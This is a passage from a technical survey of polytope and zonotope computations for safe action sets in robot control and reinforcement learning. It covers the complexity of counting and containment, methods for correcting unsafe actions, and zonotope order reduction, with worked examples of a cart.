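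The number of corners is hard to predict. Exact counting is hard, as the previous section mentioned, and Guo and Jerrum (2026) proved in *Approximate counting of vertices of 0/1 polytopes* that even estimating the number is NP-hard. Unless RP = NP, no randomised algorithm can come within any chosen percentage of the true number with probability at least ¾ in time polynomial in the length of the input and the reciprocal of the permitted error. RP = NP would mean that fast randomised methods could solve every problem in NP.

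The main ideas of the proof came from an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. Guo and Jerrum simplified its argument and wrote the proofs themselves. The construction can be illustrated with a group of robots, each with two sensors that can be on or off. Some pairs of robots work close together, and each such pair must have at least two of its four sensors on. If there are only two robots and they work close together, 11 of the 16 possible settings obey this rule. For larger groups, earlier work had shown that even estimating the number of permitted settings is NP-hard.

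We can give each sensor a coordinate between 0 and 1 and require the four coordinates of each pair of nearby robots to sum to at least 2. This short list of inequalities defines a polytope. Every permitted setting is a corner of the polytope, and Guo and Jerrum show that it has no other corners, so counting the corners means counting the permitted settings.

To see why, suppose some corner has a fractional coordinate, and call a robot affected if it has one. If both of a robot's coordinates are fractional, raising one slightly and lowering the other by the same amount, or the reverse, changes no sum. The point then lies in the middle of a segment inside the polytope, so it isn't a corner. Otherwise each affected robot has exactly one fractional coordinate, so its two coordinates don't sum to a whole number. Consider the pairs of affected robots whose four coordinates sum to exactly 2. If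 an odd number of robots formed a closed loop of such pairs, each robot's two coordinates would have to sum to 1, which is a whole number. There are therefore no odd loops, and one can divide the affected robots into two groups so that each such pair has one member in each group. Raising the fractional coordinates slightly in one group and lowering them by the same amount in the other, or the reverse, keeps these sums at 2, so again the point is not a corner.

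A program can start listing the corners of a 0/1 polytope at once and produce them steadily, but no one can say in general, even roughly, how long the full list will take. Guo and Jerrum leave open whether estimating the number of corners is also hard for *totally unimodular* systems, a well-behaved class that includes many standard problems in combinatorial optimisation.

### Merging, simplifying and comparing

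When engineers merge several lists of limits, some limits may become *redundant*, meaning that the others already imply them. To test a limit, they can maximise its left-hand side subject to all the others. If the maximum doesn't exceed the right-hand side, they can delete the limit.

Suppose the cart's battery engineer adds two limits, a₁ + 2a₂ ≤ 2.6 and 2a₁ + a₂ ≤ 2.2. Testing whether each one is redundant takes one linear program. Under the original five limits, a₁ + 2a₂ is never more than 2.5, so the first is redundant. But 2a₁ + a₂ reaches 2.5 at the corner (1, 0.5), so the second does restrict the cart.

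The same calculation can show that one rulebook implies another, by maximising the left-hand side of each limit in the second rulebook over the set that the first permits. *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems* gives an equivalent condition that is easy to check by hand. If the first rulebook permits any action at all, it implies the second exactly when one can derive each limit of the second by adding up limits of the first with nonnegative weights. For the cart, adding "turn at most 1" to "speed plus turn at most 1.5" gives a₁ + 2a₂ ≤ 2.5, which proves the battery limit of 2.6. The weights are a certificate that a reviewer can verify without trusting the program that found them.

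Checking whether one polytope contains another is hard when the outer one is described by its corners and the inner one by inequalities. Suppose a company has recorded 500 approved actions of a robot arm and accepts all mixtures of them. The arm's table of limits is a list of inequalities, so checking whether it permits anything other than those mixtures is the co-NP-complete case from the first section. Checking whether the table permits all 500 approved actions takes only 500 easy tests.

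Auxiliary variables make descriptions shorter, but eliminating them can take a lot of computation. The usual method is *Fourier–Motzkin elimination*, which Fourier discovered in 1824. It eliminates a variable t by combining every inequality that bounds t from below with every one that bounds it from above. For two motors that share an effort budget, the description from the previous section has the rows a₁ ≤ t₁, −a₁ ≤ t₁, a₂ ≤ t₂, −a₂ ≤ t₂ and t₁ + t₂ ≤ 1. The variable t₁ has two lower bounds, a₁ and −a₁, and one upper bound, 1 − t₂. Eliminating it leaves a₁ + t₂ ≤ 1 and −a₁ + t₂ ≤ 1. The variable t₂ now has two upper bounds and two lower bounds, so eliminating it gives four rows. With twenty motors, the number of budget rows doubles twenty times.

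In that example the final answer is long. In others it is short, but the intermediate lists are enormous because eliminating one variable from m inequalities can produce m²/4 of them. Tiwary proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can skip these lists in general. Computing either the facets or the corners of a shadow from an inequality description is NP-hard, even when running time is measured against the combined size of the input and output.

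The proof uses the hard comparison, which is deciding whether a set P given by inequalities lies inside a set Q given by corners. The actions that belong to both sets can be described with the inequalities of P and auxiliary weights on the corners of Q. Eliminating the weights amounts to taking a shadow, and the result is P if P lies inside Q and something smaller if it doesn't. A fast method for computing shadows would therefore decide whether P lies inside Q. A shadow is easy to compute if the corners of the higher-dimensional polytope are known. One deletes the unwanted coordinates from every corner, then uses linear programs to remove points that are no longer corners. Exchanging corners and facets in Tiwary's result shows that imposing extra equations on a set given by its corners is also NP-hard.

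Another operation is the *Minkowski sum* of two sets, which contains every sum of an action from one and an action from the other. If the wheels don't follow commands exactly, the sum of the permitted commands and the possible errors is what the cart may actually do. If both sets are given as lists of corners, their sum is easy to compute by adding every corner of one to every corner of the other and removing redundant points. If both are given as inequalities, finding the inequalities for their sum is NP-hard, though a description with auxiliary variables is again easy to write down. However, a safety engineer usually wants to shrink the permitted set until no error can lead out of it, which is easy with inequalities. If the speed and the turn can each be off by 0.1, the limit of 1.5 on their sum becomes 1.3.

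In the following table, "easy" means polynomial time, and the columns show how the engineer has described the set or sets in question.

| Operation | Inequalities | Corners | Inequalities with auxiliary variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| List all corners | open | easy | NP-hard |
| List all facets | easy | open | NP-hard |
| Estimate the number of corners | NP-hard | easy | NP-hard |
| Remove redundant entries | easy | easy | easy |
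| Intersect two sets | easy | NP-hard | easy |
| Drop coordinates (shadow) | NP-hard | easy | easy |
| Minkowski sum of two sets | NP-hard | easy | easy |
| Check that the set lies inside one given by inequalities | easy | easy | easy |
| Check that it lies inside one given by corners or with auxiliary variables | co-NP-complete | easy | co-NP-complete |

The three operations that produce a new set give a result with the same kind of description as the input. The last column is therefore favorable, because someone who keeps the auxiliary variables can do almost anything except use the result as the outer set in a comparison.

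### The linear programming results of November 2026

Almost every entry marked "easy" in the table relies on linear programming, a field in which OpenAI's models settled two famous problems. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) lists them among several results released on 24 November 2026.

One is a *strongly polynomial* algorithm for linear programming. Khachiyan had shown long before that the ellipsoid method solves linear programs in polynomial time, but his bound on the number of arithmetic steps grows with the number of digits in the data. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the bound depends only on the number of variables and inequalities. *Some Algorithmic Problems in Polytope Theory* had noted that nobody knew whether redundant inequalities could be removed in strongly polynomial time. Now they can be, because this takes only one linear program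 per inequality. Checking that one list of limits implies another can also be done in strongly polynomial time, for the same reason.

This major theoretical advance changes little for safe action sets. A robot's torque limits have a few digits each, and existing software already solves linear programs with such numbers quickly. The hard entries in the table stay hard because their difficulty doesn't come from solving linear programs. For example, the effort limit on twenty motors would still take a million rows to write out even if every linear program could be solved instantly.

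The other result concerns paths between corners. In the early days of linear programming, Warren Hirsch asked whether any two corners of an n-dimensional polytope with m facets are connected by a path of at most m − n edges. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but it exceeded the bound by only about 5%. The *polynomial Hirsch conjecture* was that the number of edges needed is always bounded by some polynomial in m and n. OpenAI disproved it with a family of polytopes in which the shortest path between some pairs of corners grows faster than any polynomial. Huiberts concludes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that no version of the simplex method that moves only along edges from corner to corner can run in polynomial time.

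Huiberts, who works on the simplex method, considers the construction's practical relevance limited. Its smallest polytope has a dimension of 10 to the power 10¹⁹. Real programs also don't stick to exact corners, because they slightly perturb the limits, among other tricks. Huiberts and colleagues had already proved that a simplex method with such perturbations runs in polynomial time. Reverse search does walk along edges, but long routes aren't a problem for it because it has to visit every corner on the route anyway.

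### Which safety tasks need these operations

Merging rule sets is the most common of these tasks, and it takes little computation when all the rules are written as inequalities. Solving one more linear program after each merge shows whether any action is left, which is worth checking because two sensible rulebooks can contradict each other. A table of limits can also be merged with a list of approved actions by adding a weight for each approved action as an auxiliary variable. Writing the merged rules as a plain list is harder.

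Withdrawing permission for an action can enlarge the description of a safe set much more than adding a limit does. Angulo and colleagues describe polytopes in n dimensions with 2n + 1 corners and n² + 1 facets. Deleting one corner and keeping all mixtures of the others raises the number of facets to 2ⁿ. With such a polytope in 20 dimensions, a company that revoked one of its 41 approved actions would go from 401 limits to 1,048,576, so it would do better to keep a list of the 40 remaining actions.

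Anyone who revises the rules, or checks a manufacturer's more detailed limits against a regulator's standard, has to prove that one rulebook implies another. The check is easy if the standard consists of plain inequalities, no matter how many auxiliary variables the manufacturer uses. If the standard itself has auxiliary variables, or is a list of approved examples, the check is co-NP-complete. It therefore makes sense to require that the standard be written in plain inequalities, even if that makes it longer.

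For that harder case, *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems* offers a linear program that can prove containment but may fail to do so even when one set lies inside the other. This error is the safer one because it creates some extra work, whereas falsely confirming containment could let an unsafe action through.

It is best to avoid eliminating auxiliary variables where possible. A controller that can solve a small linear program doesn't need them eliminated, and may well be faster with 41 inequalities than with a million. They do have to be removed if the controller can only compare numbers, or if an inspector wants to read the limits in terms of the torques alone. Even then, an engineer may be able to use the same linear program to fit a simpler set inside the projection without computing the projection.

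## Checking one action and correcting it

Once a controller has proposed an action, it only has to check whether that action is safe. This is much easier than listing corners or comparing whole sets.

Suppose the safe set is every action a with Aa ≤ b, where A has m rows and n columns. To check an action, the controller multiplies each row's n coefficients by the action's n entries, adds the products and compares the total with that row's entry of b. This takes mn multiplications and about as many additions. With n = 1,000 controls and m = 10,000 limits, that is ten million multiplications, which take a hundredth of a second on a processor that does a billion per second. Most real matrices need far fewer because a program can skip the zeros. For example, a limit on one motor's torque has one nonzero coefficient out of the thousand.

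The controller can check each limit without knowing where that limit meets the others, so it needs neither the corners nor a conversion. A box in 1,000 dimensions has 2,000 limits but about 10³⁰¹ corners. Doubling the number of dimensions quadruples the work of checking an action but squares the number of corners.

The test is this simple only if the inequalities are written in terms of the action alone. If they contain auxiliary variables, the test usually requires solving a linear program. *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions* notes that the same is true for a *zonotope*, the set of points obtained by adding to a centre any combination of fixed vectors, called generators, with weights between −1 and 1.

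### Ways to correct an unsafe action

If an action a fails the test, the usual remedy is to execute the nearest safe action x instead. Finding it is a *quadratic program*, which differs from a linear program in that the function to minimise contains squares:

minimise ½‖x − a‖² subject to Ax ≤ b.

If a single limit r·x ≤ β is in the way, there is a formula for the answer:

x = a − ((r·a − β) / ‖r‖²) r.

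The cart's action (0.9, 0.8) exceeds the tipping limit by 0.2, and ‖r‖² is 2, so the formula subtracts 0.1 from each entry and gives (0.8, 0.7). The action (1.2, 0.6) breaks both the speed limit and the tipping limit. Applying the formula to each limit in turn, speed first, gives (0.95, 0.55), which is safe, but the nearest safe action is the corner (1, 0.5). Zheng and colleagues criticise an earlier safety layer for assuming that an action breaks only one limit at a time. That assumption is hard to defend with thousands of limits, so the controller needs a solver to find the nearest safe action.

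A cheaper method is to pick a point c well inside the set and pull the unsafe action straight towards it until it becomes safe. The fraction of the way from c to a that stays inside the set is

t = the smallest value of (bᵢ − rᵢ·c) / (rᵢ·(a − c)), over all rows i where the denominator is positive.

If t is less than 1, the corrected action is c + t(a − c). With c = (0.5, 0.5), the cart's action (0.9, 0.8) has t = 0.5/0.7, about 0.71, and moves to roughly (0.79, 0.71), which is slightly further from the original action than the nearest safe action is. The calculation takes about as many multiplications as the test, since the controller can store the values of rᵢ·c. *RAYEN* (Tordesillas, Klemm and colleagues, 2023) builds this method into the last layer of a neural network.

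Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, use a variant that shrinks the whole action space into the safe set:

x = c + (λₛ/λ)(a − c),

where λₛ and λ are the distances from c, in the direction of a, to the edge of the safe set and to the edge of the action space. This moves safe actions too. The cart's action (0.7, 0.7), for example, becomes (0.6, 0.6). In exchange, no two proposed actions end up at the same place, which turns out to matter for learning.

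Many learning agents don't propose one action but a probability distribution p from which to draw one. It is then possible to *truncate* the distribution, which means setting the probability of every unsafe action to zero and scaling up the rest:

pₛ(a) = p(a)/Z if a is safe, and 0 otherwise.

Here Z is the probability that an action drawn from the original distribution p is safe. The simplest way to sample from pₛ is to draw from p until an action is safe, which takes 1/Z draws on average. If Z is tiny, a random walk called *hit-and-run* works better. From a point in the safe set, it picks a random direction, finds where the line in that direction leaves the set on both sides, and draws the next point from the segment between those two points.

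Stolz and colleagues take n³ steps of this walk per action, where n is the number of controls. That is 216 steps for six controls and a billion for 1,000. With 1,000 controls and 10,000 limits, each step takes about ten million multiplications, so choosing one action would take nearly three hours at a trillion multiplications per second.

Another option is to replace an unsafe action with a safe one drawn uniformly at random. This is easy to add to existing software, but it throws away all the information in the agent's proposal.

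Zheng and colleagues call their networks, which mix the corners of the safe set, *Vertex Networks*. For corners v₁, …, v_N, the network outputs N numbers λ₁, …, λ_N, and the action is

x = w₁v₁ + … + w_N v_N, where wᵢ = exp(λᵢ) / (exp(λ₁) + … + exp(λ_N)).

The exponentials keep the weights positive, and the division makes them add up to one. This is the only one of these methods that requires the corners, and the network needs one output for each. In the paper's hardest task, a hovercraft with two fans, the safe set has at most five corners, which hand-written rules compute. For a box in twenty dimensions, the network would need over a million outputs. Zheng and colleagues leave high-dimensional systems to future work.

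If the safe set is a zonotope, the agent can choose the weights on the generators instead. Any weights between −1 and 1 give a safe action, and computing it takes one matrix multiplication.

### What each method does to learning

Stolz and colleagues made an early comparison of random replacement, rays, generators and truncated distributions on four simulated tasks. They didn't test nearest-point correction or Vertex Networks. In the first task, a point must move around an obstacle to a goal. In the next two, a quadrotor must be stabilised, using two controls in two dimensions and four controls in three. In the last, a two-legged walker with six motors must walk. For the first three tasks, the program computes a new safe set in every state. The walker's safe set is fixed and represents a battery limit, which requires the squares of the six motor commands to add up to at most 1.

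They trained ten agents per method with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The table gives the average return per episode, where higher is better.

| Method | Obstacle | Quadrotor, 2 controls | Quadrotor, 4 controls | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −71.0 | −0.80 | −1.00 | 1.2 |
| Random replacement | −60.2 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 235 |
| Shrinking along rays | −20.5 | −0.26 | −0.63 | 1,942 |
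| Weights on generators | 18.6 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 1,444 |
| Truncated distribution | −13.7 | −0.23 | −0.66 | not run |

The four methods perform about equally well on the quadrotors, but random replacement is much worse than the alternatives on the other two tasks. The difference between rays and generators on the walker is smaller than the standard deviation of either.

The uncorrected walker learns nothing because an episode ends as soon as the walker breaks the battery limit, and more than 92% of the actions in its box-shaped action space do so. When Stolz and colleagues removed the limit, standard PPO scored 2,178, but only 0.05% of its actions would have been allowed. Shrinking along rays obeyed the limit with a return about a tenth lower than that.

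Compared with the baseline, training on the walker took 1.6 times as long with generators, 2.7 times with rays and about 170 times with truncated distributions, which is why that entry is missing. These figures are for a fixed set. The obstacle task requires a new set at every step. With generators, training took about 16 times as long as the baseline, and with rays about 19 times. Most of the extra time went into computing the sets rather than correcting the actions.

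An earlier version of this approach allowed only boxes as safe sets, with one interval per control. On the quadrotor with two controls, the program that looks for the largest safe box often found none. The sum of the two thrusts lifts this quadrotor and their difference turns it, so whether one thrust is safe depends on the other, which a box can't represent.

A more accurate set can also be harder to learn with. The walker's true safe set is a ball, which Stolz and colleagues approximated from the inside with a zonotope of 36 generators. An agent that chooses a weight for each generator then has to output 36 numbers to control six motors. In their initial experiments with only 12 generators, which permit fewer actions, this method did better relative to the ray method than it did with 36. They suggest the 36-dimensional output is the likely reason, though they didn't run a full comparison.

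Truncated distributions performed poorly partly because Stolz and colleagues treated Z, which is hard to calculate, as a constant. PPO adjusts an agent using the probabilities of its actions, and these depend on Z. The 2025 follow-up on truncated distributions estimates Z by replacing the safe set with a box inside it, a box around it or a blend of the two. Z has an exact formula for boxes if the distribution treats each control independently. The follow-up also speeds up sampling by trying up to 100 ordinary draws before it starts the random walk.

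In the obstacle task, which now included several obstacles and a three-dimensional version, agents trained with the old shortcut failed to learn, while those trained with the new estimates succeeded. Results for the quadrotor were mixed. The box around the set gave the least accurate estimates in tests with more than two dimensions, but often produced the best agents. These training tasks have only two or three controls, so they don't show whether the method works in high dimensions. There, ordinary draws rarely land in the safe set if it is small. For a ball inside a box, as with the walker, about one uniform draw in 12 is safe with six controls, but only one in 40 million with twenty.

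### Correction inside or outside the policy

Nearest-point correction causes a different problem for learning. The cart's actions (0.85, 0.75), (0.9, 0.8) and (1, 0.9) all become (0.8, 0.7), so they all earn the same reward. An agent that proposes (1, 0.9) gets no signal that (0.85, 0.75) is closer to being safe. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* and study how its effects depend on where the designer puts the correction.

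If the correction is part of the environment, the agent can propose any action and learns from experience what happens. If it is part of the policy (the rule by which the agent picks actions), the learning algorithm differentiates through the correction and so accounts for how the executed action changes with the proposed one. But this derivative is zero in the direction perpendicular to the violated limit. If the corrected action lies where several limits meet, the derivative is zero in several directions, and at a corner of the cart's set it is zero in every direction.

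The best achievable return is the same whether actions are corrected in the environment or in the policy. For algorithms that draw actions at random and learn only how good each state is, the updates are also identical, so there is no reason to compute derivatives. The two placements differ for algorithms that output one definite action, such as TD3, which Markgraf and colleagues tested on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a navigation task and the heating of a building. Without further changes, correction in the environment did clearly better on every task except the pendulum, because some of the runs with correction in the policy never converged.

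Correction in the policy and correction in the environment both work better if the agent receives a penalty that grows with the squared distance between the proposed and the executed action. When the best penalised versions of each were compared, correction in the policy did at least as well as correction in the environment on all four tasks, but it took 3 to 12 times as much computing time. For most purposes, correction in the environment with a small penalty seems the sensible default.

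The correction has to stay on after training, whichever placement the designer chooses. Zheng and colleagues trained a hovercraft controller with nearest-point correction under a strict tilt limit, then removed the correction. The controller broke the limit and missed its target.

### Hundreds or thousands of dimensions

None of these training experiments has more than a handful of controls, but researchers have timed the corrections alone on much larger outputs. Tordesillas and colleagues compared several methods on planning a path through a corridor, where the output is 16 numbers that must satisfy 168 inequalities and six equations. The table shows the time per plan, in millionths of a second, and the plan's objective value (lower is better) relative to the best possible one.

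| Method | Time | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pulling along rays | 0.69 | 1.01 |
| Mixing corners | 14 | 1.01 |
| Nearest point, only after training | 4,674 to 5,154 | 1.02 to 1.15 |
| Nearest point, during and after training | 5,054 | 11.8 |
| Exact solution with Gurobi, a commercial solver | 1,515 | 1 |

Mixing corners worked well but needed a network with 197 times as many parameters, because the set has so many corners. Pulling along rays was about 7,000 times faster than nearest-point correction. That figure exaggerates the difference between the methods, because the nearest-point software was slow. Gurobi found the best plan from scratch in a third of the time that software needed for a correction. The software is a general-purpose package that Markgraf and colleagues also used. The high cost in the fourth row may be another effect of the lost derivatives.

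For larger outputs, Tordesillas and colleagues report that enforcing 1,000 quadratic limits on 1,000 numbers adds 8 milliseconds. If every limit involves every pair of numbers, this takes about a billion multiplications, a hundred times as many as testing 10,000 linear limits. They also enforced the constraint that a 300 × 300 matrix that depends on 10,000 numbers has no negative eigenvalues, which added 12 milliseconds. On a real four-legged robot, the method kept the joint torques within their limits in a control loop that ran 400 times a second.

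The speed depends on preparation done before the network runs, when a program removes redundant limits and finds the interior point c by solving for the action with the most room to spare. *Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) argues that this preparation takes a lot of computation and that the method doesn't directly apply when the set changes with the network's input, as most safe action sets do. A controller could find a new c at every step, but for linear limits that means solving a linear program each time.

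Their alternative is a faster way to find the nearest point. It gives each limit an auxiliary variable that must equal the limit's left-hand side. An action is then safe if these equalities hold and each auxiliary variable is within its bound. For each of these two conditions alone, a simple formula gives the nearest point that satisfies it. The algorithm alternates between the two formulas, with a correction term in each round, and converges to the nearest safe action as long as some action satisfies all the limits with some margin. For 1,000 controls and 10,000 limits, each round takes roughly twice as many multiplications as the test, if the coefficients stay fixed so that a program can invert one matrix in advance.

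Grontas and colleagues report that their network solves a single planning problem faster than traditional solvers at modest accuracy, and that its advantage is much greater on batches. But a real controller has to stop after finitely many rounds, and the action may then still slightly violate some inequalities. An engineer can deal with this by tightening every limit a little and running the ordinary test on the result. Because the test takes so little compute, the safety argument doesn't have to rely on the solver, as long as the controller has a known safe action, such as braking, to use when an action fails the test.

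### Empty sets and useless actions

All of these methods assume that there is a safe action to find. If the limits contradict each other, as they can when a robot has to obey several at once, the set is empty and has no nearest point, interior point or corners. Grontas and colleagues assume that this never happens, and Markgraf and colleagues define their correction only for states with at least one safe action. When no action within the motors' limits leads to a safe state, Zheng and colleagues' controller picks the possible action that comes closest, which on the pendulum means full torque in one direction. This is reasonable, but it no longer guarantees safety. A linear program can detect an empty set, but by then it may be too late to avoid it. The designer has to prevent it earlier, which is why Krasowski and colleagues require every safe action to leave another one available.

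A safe action may also be useless. In one version of the hovercraft task, the craft may tilt by at most 0.01 radians, about half a degree. It has to tilt to move sideways, so it never reaches its target, although every action it takes is safe. With a limit of 0.25 radians, about 14 degrees, it reaches the target.

The safe action nearest to the proposed one may not be useful, even if a useful safe action exists. Suppose the cart is heading for a shelf and the proposed action is to drive straight on. The nearest safe action is to drive straight on more slowly, and repeating this correction brings the cart to a halt in front of the shelf. A sharp turn would get the cart past the shelf, but it is further from the proposed action.

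The designer can change how the distance between actions is measured. If a change in turning counts four times as much as a change in speed in the squared distance, the correction of (0.9, 0.8) becomes (0.74, 0.76) instead of (0.8, 0.7), so the cart slows down more and keeps more of its turn. This is still a quadratic program, but no fixed weighting will make the cart go around the shelf, which requires a controller that plans several steps ahead and takes the limits into account. Zheng and colleagues remark that if a machine has time to solve an optimisation problem at every step, it is often better to use that time for planning than for correcting a learned policy.

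## Zonotopes and ellipsoids as cheaper substitutes

Computing a safe set from a model of the machine mostly involves linear maps, which turn actions into their effects, and Minkowski sums, which add the possible errors. Both are NP-hard in general for polytopes described by lists of inequalities, so engineers often use a simpler shape instead. That shape must fit inside the original set (an inner approximation) if it describes permitted actions, and must contain the original set (an outer approximation) if it describes errors or states that might occur.

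### A centre and a list of generators

The most common replacement is the zonotope, which the previous section introduced. In symbols, it consists of all points

c + β₁g₁ + … + βₚgₚ, with every weight βᵢ between −1 and 1,

where c is the centre and g₁, …, gₚ are the generators. Take the centre (0.5, 0.5) and the generators (0.25, 0), (0, 0.25) and (0.25, −0.25). The first generator alone gives a horizontal segment of length 0.5. The second sweeps this segment up and down into a square, and the third sweeps the square diagonally. The result is a hexagon with corners (0.5, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0.5), (0.5, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0.5). It lies inside the cart's safe set and touches the tipping limit along a whole side.

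Suppose an action a changes the machine's state by Ma, where M is a matrix. Applying M to every point of a zonotope gives exactly another zonotope, with centre Mc and generators Mg₁, …, Mgₚ, even if M drops some dimensions. The Minkowski sum of two zonotopes is also a zonotope, whose centre is the sum of their centres and whose generators are those of both. If the cart's speed and turn can each be off by 0.1, adding the generators (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1) to the hexagon's list describes every combination of speed and turn the cart may actually carry out.

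It is also easy to check a zonotope against a list of limits. The largest value of r·a over the zonotope is

r·c + |r·g₁| + … + |r·gₚ|,

because the best choice is to set each weight to 1 or −1, whichever helps. For the tipping limit, r is (1, 1) and the hexagon reaches 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0 = 1.5, exactly the limit. With the two error generators it reaches 1.7, so some permitted commands could tip the cart.

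Testing a single action takes more work, because the action doesn't come with its weights. Kulmburg and Althoff (2021), in *On the co-NP-Completeness of the Zonotope Containment Problem*, write the test as a linear program with p + 1 variables. It finds weights that reproduce the action and whose largest absolute value, ω, is as small as possible. The action is in the zonotope if ω is at most 1. For the cart's action (0.9, 0.8), the best weights are 1.4, 1.4 and 0.2, so ω = 1.4 and the action is outside the zonotope. Dividing the action's distance from the centre by ω moves it back along a ray to the zonotope's boundary, at about (0.79, 0.71), so the same linear program can also be used to correct the action. If a zonotope has exactly n linearly independent generators, it is a *parallelotope*. Each action then has only one possible set of weights, which can be found by solving n equations.

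The zonotope that Stolz and colleagues used for the six-motor walker shows how much storage this saves. Its 36 generators and centre take 37 × 6 = 222 numbers. A zonotope with p generators in n dimensions can have up to

2 × [C(p − 1, 0) + C(p − 1, 1) + … + C(p − 1, n − 1)]

corners, which is 768,336 for the walker. The maximum number of facets, which Kulmburg and Althoff give as 2 × C(p, n − 1), is 753,984. The description is short because it is an extended formulation, with the weights as auxiliary variables and two inequalities for each weight.

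### Intersections and surplus generators

Every zonotope is symmetric about its centre, because reversing the sign of every weight takes a point to its mirror image. Intersecting a zonotope with another set often breaks this symmetry. For example, the square of all speeds and turns between 0 and 1 is a zonotope, but the tipping limit cuts off one corner and leaves the opposite one. Merging two rulebooks therefore usually gives a set that is not a zonotope.

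A centrally symmetric set isn't necessarily a zonotope either. The earlier effort limit, under which the absolute torques add up to at most 1, defines a cross-polytope, which is centrally symmetric. Eisenbrand, Rothvoss and colleagues point out in *Optimal Zonotope Containment via Adaptive Gaussian Sampling* (2026) that a cross-polytope is not a zonotope in more than two dimensions. With three motors, its facets are triangles, which lack the central symmetry that every facet of a zonotope must have.

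Minkowski sums cause a problem that builds up more slowly, because each one adds generators to the zonotope. Engineers measure this growth by the zonotope's *order*, p/n, which is the number of generators p divided by the dimension n. If a six-dimensional model adds six error generators at every step, a prediction 100 steps ahead has 600 more generators. Programs therefore have to reduce the order from time to time.

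Most reduction methods enclose the zonotope in a slightly larger one. *Boxing* replaces the surplus generators with a box around them. In the hexagon, boxing (0.25, −0.25) gives (0.25, 0) and (0, 0.25), which merge with the two generators already there. The result is the full square, which includes (1, 1), an action that tips the cart over. *Absorption* instead picks n generators as a basis, writes each surplus generator as a combination of them, and lengthens the basis generators accordingly.

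An enclosure works for predicting where a machine might go, but not for a set of permitted actions, which must not grow. Replacing two of the set's generators with their sum forces their weights to be equal, so it can only remove actions. Merging (0.25, 0) with (0.25, −0.25) turns the hexagon into a parallelogram and reduces its area from 0.75 to 0.5. The loss is usually smaller when there are more generators to choose from. *Scalable Zonotopic Under-approximation of Backward Reachable Sets for Uncertain Linear Systems* (2021) uses 29,000 random zonotopes to test a method that combines generators. In the cases it presents, lowering the order by one left the volume almost unchanged if the original order was above three.

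Errors from boxing can compound, which is called the *wrapping effect*. If the machine's dynamics rotate a square by 45° at each step and the program then draws a new upright box around it, the area doubles each time. After ten steps, the box's area is 1,024 times too large.

Krsmanović, Ladner and Finkbeiner (2026), in *RAZeR*, choose how to simplify a zonotope by looking one step ahead. For each surplus generator, their program estimates how much boxing and absorption would each inflate the set after the next linear map, and picks the one that would inflate it less. They compared the method with four established ones on eleven nonlinear scenarios. In almost all of them, it gave a tighter final set than the best established method for that scenario, and it took about 10% longer on average. It did worse on a few benchmarks, probably because its predictions of the next map were inaccurate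 there.

By contrast, *Robust explicit model predictive control for hybrid linear systems with parameter uncertainties* (2023) compares seven reduction methods on a pendulum model and finds very similar volume errors for all of them. But it reduces each zonotope only once, while Krsmanović and colleagues measure the set after many reductions. The choice of method probably matters little for a single reduction but much more over a long series.

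### Checking whether one zonotope lies inside another

A controller often needs to check whether all the states that an action could lead to are safe. It can do this quickly with the formula for r·a above if the safe states are given by inequalities. But Kulmburg and Althoff proved that the check is co-NP-complete when the safe states form a zonotope, and their proof shows that it is hard even if the states the action could lead to form a cube.

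One exact method is to test every corner of the inner zonotope. At a thousand linear programs per second, testing the walker's 768,336 corners takes nearly 13 minutes. According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), the running time grows roughly as the number of generators raised to the power n − 1. The paper also proves that an exponent proportional to the dimension n is unavoidable under the exponential time hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

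The linear test mentioned earlier, which Sadra Sadraddini and Russ Tedrake give in *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems*, is much faster but can miss containment. Let X be the matrix whose columns are the inner generators, Y the same for the outer generators, and x and y the two centres. The test looks for a matrix Γ and a vector γ with

X = YΓ and y − x = Yγ,

such that the absolute values in each row of Γ and γ together add up to at most 1. In other words, it writes each inner generator as a combination of outer generators and checks that no outer generator is used more than once in total.

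Suppose the cart may take any action within 0.3 of (0.5, 0.5) in speed and within 0.2 in turn. This box has generators (0.3, 0) and (0, 0.2). To see whether it fits in the hexagon, write

- (0.3, 0) = 1 × (0.25, 0) + 0.2 × (0, 0.25) + 0.2 × (0.25, −0.25);
- (0, 0.2) = 0.8 × (0, 0.25).

The totals for the three outer generators are 1, 0.2 + 0.8 = 1 and 0.2. None exceeds 1, so the box fits inside the hexagon. Multiplying these shares by the weights of any action in the box gives valid weights for the hexagon.

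The test can fail even when the inner zonotope fits, because it uses one fixed rule for turning inner weights into outer weights. Containment only requires that suitable outer weights exist for each point, and these may depend on the point in a more complicated way. Sadraddini and Tedrake had to search for an example where this matters, and found one in three dimensions where the inner zonotope fits but passes the test only after shrinking by 0.85%. They also tried over 10,000 random zonotopes in three to ten dimensions, with at most 12 generators each. The unnecessary shrinking was less than 1% for nearly 98% of them and never more than 10%. They expect more unnecessary shrinking in higher dimensions, where checking the true answer becomes too slow.

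Kulmburg, Schäfer and Althoff (2024), in *Approximability of the Containment Problem for Zonotopes and Ellipsotopes*, later proved a bound on the loss. Let s be the smallest factor by which the outer zonotope must be scaled to contain the inner one. The linear program's estimate of s lies between s and √m · s, where m is the number of inner generators (plus one if the centres differ). Containment holds if the estimate is at most 1 and fails if it exceeds √m. In between, the test is inconclusive. When the outer set is a parallelotope, the estimate is exact.

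For a walker-sized set with 36 generators, √m is 6, far worse than anything seen in the random trials. But the same paper proves that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a constant approximation factor for all zonotopes unless RP = NP.

Eisenbrand and colleagues improved the guarantee with a randomised algorithm whose error depends on the dimension instead of the number of generators. Their outer set can be any convex body, as long as a program can test whether a given point belongs to it. If the inner zonotope sticks out, some limit holds for the outer set but not for the whole inner one. The algorithm doesn't know which limit this is, so it searches in random directions:

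1. Rescale the space so that the generators are spread fairly evenly over all directions.
2. Draw a random direction from a Gaussian distribution and record a point of the inner zonotope that leans that way.
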